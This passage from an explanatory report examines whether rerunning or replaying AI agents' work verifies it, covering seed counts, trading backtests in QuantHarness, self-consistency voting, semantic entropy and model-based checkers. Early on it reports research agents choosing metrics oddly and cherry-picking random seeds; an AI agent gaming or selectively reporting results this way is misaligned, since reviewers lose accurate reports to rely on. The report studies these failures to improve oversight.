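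The systems also made odd choices of metric, though Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems picked whichever metric looked better. When the task description listed two metrics in one order, Agent Laboratory reported only the first in all 20 runs. With the order reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 often used its own metrics instead.

These systems used older models, so the rates may not apply to current agents. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, found that newer agents rarely cheated in preliminary experiments when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. Cherry-picking random seeds was one of the few kinds of cheating they did see.

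Honest mistakes can also go undetected in a replay. *AIRA_2* (2026) describes an agent whose program reported a perfect error score of 0.0 in a prediction contest. The program had stored the correct answers as text but configured the scoring function for numbers, so the function returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted. The search treated this as its best result. Rerunning the program with any seed would give 0.0 again, whereas a separate scoring program could expose the error.

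*Infinity Machine* (2026) describes another self-improving research agent, which sensibly guards against such results by holding any gain above 0.3 for human review instead of adopting it automatically.

Reviewers can find more of these problems if they have the logs and code as well as the paper. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to identify flawed projects in sets where half were flawed. It was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% when it had the logs and code as well. It still wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, so its verdicts need checking too.

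### Replaying a trading strategy in QuantHarness

The experiment behind a trading strategy is usually a backtest, which applies the strategy to past prices and calculates what it would have earned. If the strategy follows fixed rules, the backtest may use no random numbers, in which case it will give the same result under every seed.

*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes QuantHarness, a system that turns a written request into a tested trading strategy. A language model writes down the trading rules, matches them to available data and writes the code. The system then validates the code and runs a backtest. A model called the Judge reviews the evidence and recommends whether to accept the strategy. If the Judge recommends acceptance, another program checks that the files still match the approved version and stores a final copy, a step called freezing.

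Mao and colleagues tested whether QuantHarness's records were good enough for a replay, using 44 records from 30 tasks. In 16 records, the strategy stayed the same after approval. In another 14, the researchers altered the file after approval and QuantHarness blocked the freeze. In the remaining 14, they switched off that safeguard and QuantHarness froze the altered file.

A language model acting as auditor then had to collect the evidence from each record with at most twelve calls to its search tools. It tried this on three views of the same records.

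| What the auditor could use | Evidence it found | Successful replays |
|---|---|---|
| Files organised by stage, with links between them | 100% | 44 of 44 |
| The same files with numbered names and no organisation | 43.2% | 0 of 44 |
| Final files only | 27.6% | 0 of 44 |

The two zeros mean that no backtest ran, not that the backtests gave different results, because the auditor never found all ten items needed to start one. With only the final files, it could not have succeeded because the other files were missing. The numbered view contained them, but the organised view also had a tool that could look up several items in one call. The comparison therefore tests the organisation and the search tool together, and a larger allowance of calls might have narrowed the gap.

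In each of the 44 successes, the replay ran validation and the backtest again on stored market data, and the code, data choices, validation outcome and backtest status matched. A success did not require the same trades or the same profit. The replay reused the Judge's saved recommendation, so it did not test whether the Judge would approve the strategy a second time.

All 14 wrongly frozen files also passed, because the replay was supposed to reproduce what had happened, including mistakes. The alteration was only an added comment, so it did not change how the strategy traded, but the result shows that a record can be complete enough to replay a bad approval.

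### What a backtest on frozen prices cannot test

Repeating a backtest does not correct for having picked the best of several strategies. Strategies are commonly scored by the Sharpe ratio, which is roughly the annual return divided by how much returns fluctuate. Measured over one year, the Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no real advantage varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If an agent tries ten such strategies and their results are independent, the highest ratio will be about 1.5 on average. A ratio of 1.5 would make the strategy look good, and repeating its backtest would give the same ratio every time.

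New seeds can't fix this, because there is only one history of prices. The strategy needs to be tested on prices that the agent did not use when choosing it, ideally from a later period.

A repeated backtest also repeats any mistake in how it uses the data. If a strategy uses the day's closing price to decide what to buy that morning, it earns the same impossible profit on every run. Every run also repeats any unrealistic assumptions about trading costs or about whether large orders would move the price.

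Mao and colleagues tested the systems on later prices in a separate evaluation. On five open-ended tasks that required a predictive model, each system could compare its candidates up to three times on prices from September to December 2025. It then had one final test on prices from January to May 2026 and could not revise the strategy afterwards.

Strategies from OpenHands, a general coding agent, returned on average 8.1 percentage points less in the final period than in the selection period. Those from OpenAI's Codex CLI returned 6.5 points less, while those from QuantHarness returned 2.4 points more. These gaps reflect both overfitting and changes in the market, and five tasks are too few to separate the two.

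On ten other tasks, which asked for daily trading rules, QuantHarness produced a strategy that ran correctly every time. The strategies' annualised return in the final backtest still averaged −3.3%, which was the best result of the six systems.

### How many seeds a reviewer should ask for

The answer depends on the smallest gain that would matter and on how much the difference between the methods varies from seed to seed. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, explained the statistics for agents that learn by trial and error. For a paired comparison, the formula given earlier for detecting a true gain of δ becomes

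n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s²/δ²,

where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. The next table applies this to two methods whose scores each have a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

| True gain | Seeds if scores are unrelated (s = 1.13) | Seeds if their correlation is 0.75 (s = 0.57) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 points | 7 | 2 |
| 0.6 points | 28 | 7 |
| 0.3 points | 112 | 28 |

The formula assumes that s is known, but in practice s has to be estimated from the runs themselves, so it is safer to add two or three seeds to each figure. For the agent that claimed 81.2%, a reviewer could ask for about ten fresh seeds of each method, or about 30 if a gain of 0.6 points would be enough to justify the change. Basing the calculation on the agent's reported gain is a mistake, since selection may have inflated it.

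The variation can be much larger than in this example. In Reveron-Fonseca's maze, detecting a 20-point gap takes 3 seeds, a 10-point gap takes 11, and a 5-point gap takes 43.

If s is unknown, *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests estimating it from a pilot of about ten seeds. If the agent used the pilot to choose its method, the final comparison should use new seeds.

Many papers use three seeds, which is enough to detect only large effects. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) points out that a 95% confidence interval from three pairs uses a multiplier of 4.303 instead of the usual 1.96. If the standard deviation of the paired differences were 1.13, the interval would extend 2.8 points on either side of the mean. A sign test, which counts only how often each method wins, cannot give a p-value below 0.25 with three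 pairs, even if the new method wins all of them. It takes six wins out of six to get below 0.05.

*A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a paper on modelling droplets, reports that some differences that looked decisive with one seed did not hold up with three. It also notes that three seeds can rule out a large effect but not a small one.

Sometimes the necessary runs cost too much. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* describes a possible gain from using an improved agent to direct further improvements, but says a definitive comparison would be prohibitively expensive. The reviewer can then accept the result as preliminary, but should not treat a replay of the one available run as a substitute for runs with other seeds.

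More test questions measure each trained model more precisely, but only training again shows whether a gain recurs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of training with random rewards, notes that 200 test questions do not provide 200 independent training seeds. In Reveron-Fonseca's study, evaluating each trained agent three times instead of once reduced the number of seeds needed for a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36.

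More seeds cannot make up for too little data. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 seeds to estimate the memory agent's lead to within 5 points on his 64 fixed test maps. He would need 178 to claim the same precision for new maps, and he recommends adding maps instead.

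## When agreement between answers is evidence that they are right

Suppose an agent makes the right decision on 60% of payment alerts. An engineer asks it to decide one alert again, and the second decision matches the first. The more often the agent repeats its right decisions compared with its wrong ones, the more this match raises the probability that the decision is right.

### What one match is worth

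If 600 of 1,000 proposals are right and right proposals repeat 90% of the time, 540 of the right ones will match on a rerun. If wrong proposals repeat 30% of the time, 120 of the 400 wrong ones will match too. Of the 660 matches, 540 are right, so a match raises the probability that a proposal is right from 0.60 to 0.82. If wrong proposals repeat 80% of the time instead, 320 of them match, and a match raises the probability to only 0.63 (540 of 860).

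This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. If P is the starting probability, r the share of right proposals that repeat, and w the share of wrong ones that repeat, then

probability of being right after a match = P × r / (P × r + (1 − P) × w).

Every proposal repeats, right or wrong, in both exact playback and regeneration under deterministic serving. So r and w are both 1, and the probability that a proposal is right stays at 0.60.

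| Wrong proposals that repeat | Right after a match | Right after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 18% |
| 80% | 63% | 43% |
| 100% (exact playback, where right ones also always repeat) | 60% | No mismatches |

With these numbers, a mismatch is stronger evidence than a match. The strength of a match as evidence depends only on the ratio r/w, which is 3 in the top row, about 1.1 in the middle row and 1 in playback.

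The ratio can also fall below 1. A correct patch can be written in many ways, so if the check compares text, right patches might repeat 20% of the time and wrong ones 30%. A match would then lower the probability that the patch is right from 60% to 50%.

Further reruns help only if wrong proposals have a fresh chance to change each time. If every rerun is independent, three matches in a row raise the probability that a proposal is right to 98% when w is 30%, and to 68% when w is 80%. If instead 90% of right proposals and 30% of wrong ones always repeat, and the others never do, the first match still raises the probability to 82%, but further matches don't change it.

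### Voting over sampled answers

The best-known use of agreement is a method called self-consistency. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem several times at a temperature above zero, writing out its reasoning each time, and took the most common final answer. They expected this to work because different sound arguments should lead to the same answer, while mistakes should lead to different ones, which would make w low.

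On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, voting over 40 answers raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. The gain depends on the model producing the right answer reasonably often. UL2, a much smaller model, scored 0% both with and without voting on a puzzle about joining the last letters of words.

The right answer wins a vote if it gets more votes than any single wrong answer, even without a majority. If it appears 40% of the time and the other 60% is split evenly among six wrong answers, a large vote will nearly always be right. If the other 60% all goes to one wrong answer, a vote over five answers is right 32% of the time and a vote over 15 only 21%, both worse than the 40% from asking once.

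Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting over repeated answers is less likely to be right than a single answer. He used GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and drew at least 64 answers per question from two small, older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Voting reduced the chance of being right on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama.

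Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because a few questions gained a lot. The count of harmed questions also includes those where accuracy fell only slightly, so it makes voting look worse than it was. For a replay check, the results on the questions where the answers agreed most are more worrying. Qwen's most common answer was right on 52.5% of those questions, and Llama's on 28.6%, which is barely better than guessing.

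### High agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested agreement as a confidence score on a larger scale, using 265,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, 50 per case, on GPQA Diamond and the AIME mathematics problems. Agreement was positively but loosely correlated with correctness in every comparison, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

His GPQA figures allow a direct estimate of the Bayes ratio if "a match" means that at least 80% of the 50 answers agreed.

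| Model | Majority answers that were right | Right when at least 80% agreed | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted to reason first | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |

For GPT-4.1, high agreement was about as good evidence of a right answer as a match in the pessimistic example above. The model reached 80% agreement on 77% of cases, but 48% of the majority answers in those cases were wrong, so a pipeline that approved them would have approved nearly as many wrong answers as right ones.

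The students wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, and a few of the benchmark's official answers may be wrong. Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions and again found that GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other more than the mini model's did but were no more accurate. He also found that stopping as soon as the answers reached a consensus took 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors.

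These models do not reason at length before they answer, whereas most leading models now do. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, used Qwen3 to isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 is an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. He drew eight answers per problem and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem were identical.

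Reasoning made identical errors more common in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the larger model, the rate rose from 30% to 49% on open-ended mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA Diamond. These rates leave out reruns in which a wrong answer becomes right, so they are somewhat higher than w.

Reasoning also made the models right more often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. In the Bayes calculation, P and w both rose, and their effects on voting roughly cancelled out. On the open-ended mathematics set, voting over eight answers removed about a quarter of the errors whether or not the models reasoned. A reviewer would therefore see fewer wrong proposals from a reasoning model, but a rerun would be less likely to expose the remaining ones.

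Althoubi tested seven ways of giving more weight to answers that seem more confident. Across eight models and five benchmarks, none beat a plain vote after he corrected for the number of comparisons.

In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied why a model's wrong answers agree across runs. For each question, they used some runs to estimate which wrong answers the model tended to give, then simulated independent draws with the same tendencies. If the simulation produces as much agreement as the real runs, a stable tendency towards particular wrong answers is enough to explain the agreement.

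A stable preference was enough to explain the agreement in all five open models that Zhang and colleagues tested. In Ding's data for GPT-4.1, it explained 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The two sets of data came from different procedures, so the difference between GPT-4.1 and the open models may not reflect the models. Zhang and colleagues call agreement "graded evidence, not certification". Where a stable preference causes the agreement, drawing more answers only measures that preference more precisely.

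### Semantic entropy

Voting needs short answers that a program can count. For answers written as ordinary sentences, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups them by meaning, then measures how widely they are spread across the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go in the same group because they mean the same thing.

The method samples about ten answers to a question. A language model or a smaller specialised program compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. The method then calculates entropy, the measure of spread described earlier, over the groups. High entropy is a warning that the answers may be made up.

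One of their examples is a question about which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets. Asked the same question repeatedly, the model sometimes correctly names KRAS G12C and sometimes names a different variant, KRAS G12D. A reviewer who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to suspect a problem.

Grouping requires judgement about what counts as the same answer. Asked when a television service launched, the model sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. The method put these answers in different groups and raised a false alarm.

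For longer texts, the method splits the text into factual claims, writes questions that each claim would answer, and has the model answer those questions from scratch. Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 150 claims from biographies written by GPT-4.

Each method's score is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. A coin toss would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.790, while entropy without the grouping averaged 0.691. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reports that a later version of semantic entropy performs as well with 41% fewer samples on average.

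Farquhar and colleagues targeted only arbitrary errors, meaning those where changing the random seed can change the answer. They state that the method does not help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested semantic entropy on errors that models repeat. They took questions that a model got wrong with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 answers had the same meaning as the original. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones.

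A score below 0.5 means that the method tended to rate the wrong answers as safer than the right ones. This happens because a self-consistent error, by definition, always has the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary.

In a pilot for *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), about 12% of one small model's false answers were identical in all ten samples. Tan and colleagues compared nine models of different sizes and found that larger models made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. If that trend continues, matching answers from better models will be right more often, but the match itself will be weaker evidence that they are right.

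### Making wrong answers less likely to repeat

A better check would lower w without lowering r by much. At a minimum, the second answer has to come from a new attempt. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines systems that check a model's provisional answer at several points in one line of reasoning and stop when it settles. These answers aren't independent because they share most of the same earlier reasoning, so if an early step is wrong, they will all be wrong.

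Sharing a seed between cases causes a related problem. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the answers were drawn independently, but did find one when all the questions in a pass shared a random seed or the same worked examples in the prompt. A team that uses one seed for a whole batch may therefore see many cases change together, and should be wary of treating them as independent.

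**Varied wording.** An engineer can ask the same question in different words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that disappear under an equivalent phrasing from errors that recur however the question is put. Rewording can expose only those that disappear. (Confusingly, the paper calls the recurring errors "confabulations", the word that Farquhar and colleagues use for errors that vary.)

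Some changes to the input, such as reordering multiple-choice options, should not change the answer. Ding shuffled the options in 48 GPQA questions and asked GPT-4.1 mini to answer each version 50 times. Its majority answer kept the same content across the orders in only 35% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 29%. GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in 56% of questions, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 39%. The drops in accuracy are uncertain because there were so few questions, but much of the original agreement clearly depended on an option's position in the list.

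Other changes should alter the answer. For a payment alert, an engineer could replace a sanctions match with a clean result and see whether the agent still escalates it for the same reason. An agent that gives the same decision either way is consistent because it ignores the evidence, as the Jev gate did when it allowed referrals with no date. This check takes more work than a plain rerun because someone has to know the right decision for each version.

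Models trained by different companies can make the same mistakes, so their answers are not fully independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

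In Ding's smaller test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got 15 questions wrong and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Tan and colleagues are more optimistic, finding that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's self-consistent errors were also self-consistent errors for a larger Llama model. This is compatible with the 60% from Kim and colleagues, who counted only questions that both models got wrong. The 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the Llama model got right.

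For a replay check, w combines the two. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the cases that the first gets wrong, and picks the same wrong answer in 60% of those. Then w is 30%. If the second model also agrees with 90% of the first model's right answers, a match raises the probability that the answer is right from 60% to 82%. If the second model is instead wrong on every case that the first gets wrong, w is 60% and the probability rises to only 69%. A second model can therefore be a much better check than a rerun, but a team needs cases with known answers to find out whether it is.

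An independent checker tests the proposed answer instead of producing another one. It might substitute a solution back into an equation, or run a patch against tests written from the requirements. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) describes a checker by the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts, which replace r and w in the formula. In the original example, if a checker accepts 90% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones, its acceptance raises the probability that a proposal is right from 60% to 96%.

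A language model is a weaker checker if it makes the same mistakes as the model it checks, because it marks those mistakes as right. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Asking such a judge several times brings back the original problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that repeated verdicts on one answer are not independent. If the judge accepts a wrong answer on 60% of attempts, a majority of five verdicts will accept it 68% of the time, and a majority of 15 will accept it 79% of the time.

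### Right answers that appear only once

Requiring agreement can also make a pipeline discard right answers. Suppose an agent solves a hard problem on one attempt in 20, and its wrong answers vary. If the pipeline keeps only solutions that the next attempt reproduces, it will discard 95% of the right ones. Yet in 50 attempts the agent has a 92% chance of finding at least one right solution, and a reliable checker could pick it out.

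When right answers are rare, the checker has to reject nearly all the wrong ones. If it accepts 95% of right solutions and 1% of wrong ones, 83% of the solutions it accepts from this agent will be right. If it accepts 10% of wrong ones instead, only a third will be right. A proof checker or an exact calculation can meet the 1% standard, but a language model acting as judge may not.

Voting can fail even when most answers are valid, if the votes are split among several different valid answers. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) analyzes the case in which m valid answers share a total probability ρ equally and one invalid answer has probability 1 − ρ. Voting over many samples picks the invalid answer whenever 1 − ρ is larger than ρ/m. A checker that always ranks valid answers above invalid ones succeeds if any valid answer appears among the samples, so its success rate is the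 pass@k measure described earlier, with ρ as the chance of success on one attempt.

If ten valid answers each appear 6% of the time and one invalid answer appears 40% of the time, a vote over many samples will almost always choose the invalid one, even though 60% of the samples are valid. A checker that recognizes valid answers would find one within five samples 99% of the time. The same can happen with code changes if a tempting shortcut looks much the same each time.

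*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) compares a trained verifier (a model that scores finished answers) with voting, using 32 samples per problem. The paper's table covers only problems with at least one right and one wrong sample. Countdown is a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Problems | Verifier picked a right answer | Voting picked a right answer |
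|---|---|---|
| Countdown, right answers in the minority | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, right answers in the majority | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the minority | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, right answers in the majority | 92.7% | 99.7% |

The verifier was most useful where the most common answer was likely to be wrong. On GSM8K, it also overruled some correct majorities, which cancelled most of its advantage and left the overall difference within the noise. Developers can't know in advance whether the majority will be right on a new problem, but they can test the verifier on problems with known answers before letting it overrule a vote.

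Selecting among answers can't help if none of them is right. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), the majority vote over 16 answers was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, 43% of the time at least one of the answers was still right. In the other 57% of cases none was, so getting a right answer required new attempts or a better model.

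Such figures can exaggerate how often a checker could pick out the right answer to a multiple-choice question. In the study of Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions. But if each question has four options, 15 models guessing at random and independently would include the right answer just as often. A reviewer would almost always have the right answer among the guesses, but no way to tell from them which one it was.

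If a good checker exists, it makes sense to run it before any test of agreement. The pipeline can then keep a solution that the checker confirms even if it appeared only once, just as it should keep a confirmed crash that appeared once in a hundred runs.

### How people respond to consistent and inconsistent answers

A replay check may affect how reviewers judge proposals as well as which ones they see. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), researchers asked people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT to answer factual questions. One participant trusted it less because its answers to simple questions were inconsistent. The researchers identified inconsistency as one of three features likely to affect how much people rely on an answer, along with explanations and sources.

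*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) includes an experiment with a fictional AI system called Theta. Participants relied on its inconsistent responses less than on its consistent ones, but still did so 62% of the time. The figure was 57% among those who had first watched a video presenting language models as machines.

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) gave people one or more AI-written passages answering the same question, some of which disagreed. This is closer to what a reviewer would see if a pipeline displayed all its reruns. Disagreement lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability but improved their understanding of the information, which is a reason to show reviewers the conflicting answers instead of only a pass or fail result.

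None of these experiments tested whether a label such as "replayed" changes what reviewers approve, and a brief search found no other study that did. People who distrust inconsistent answers may well trust consistent ones more, which would be a mistake where wrong answers repeat nearly as often as right ones.

In a suitable experiment, researchers would give reviewers a mix of right and wrong proposals that had all passed a replay, and show the label "replay passed" to only half the reviewers. If those who saw the label approved more of the wrong proposals, or spent less time checking them, the label would be doing harm. The researchers could also vary the wording, to see whether reviewers check more carefully when the label says "the same model gave this answer five times" instead.
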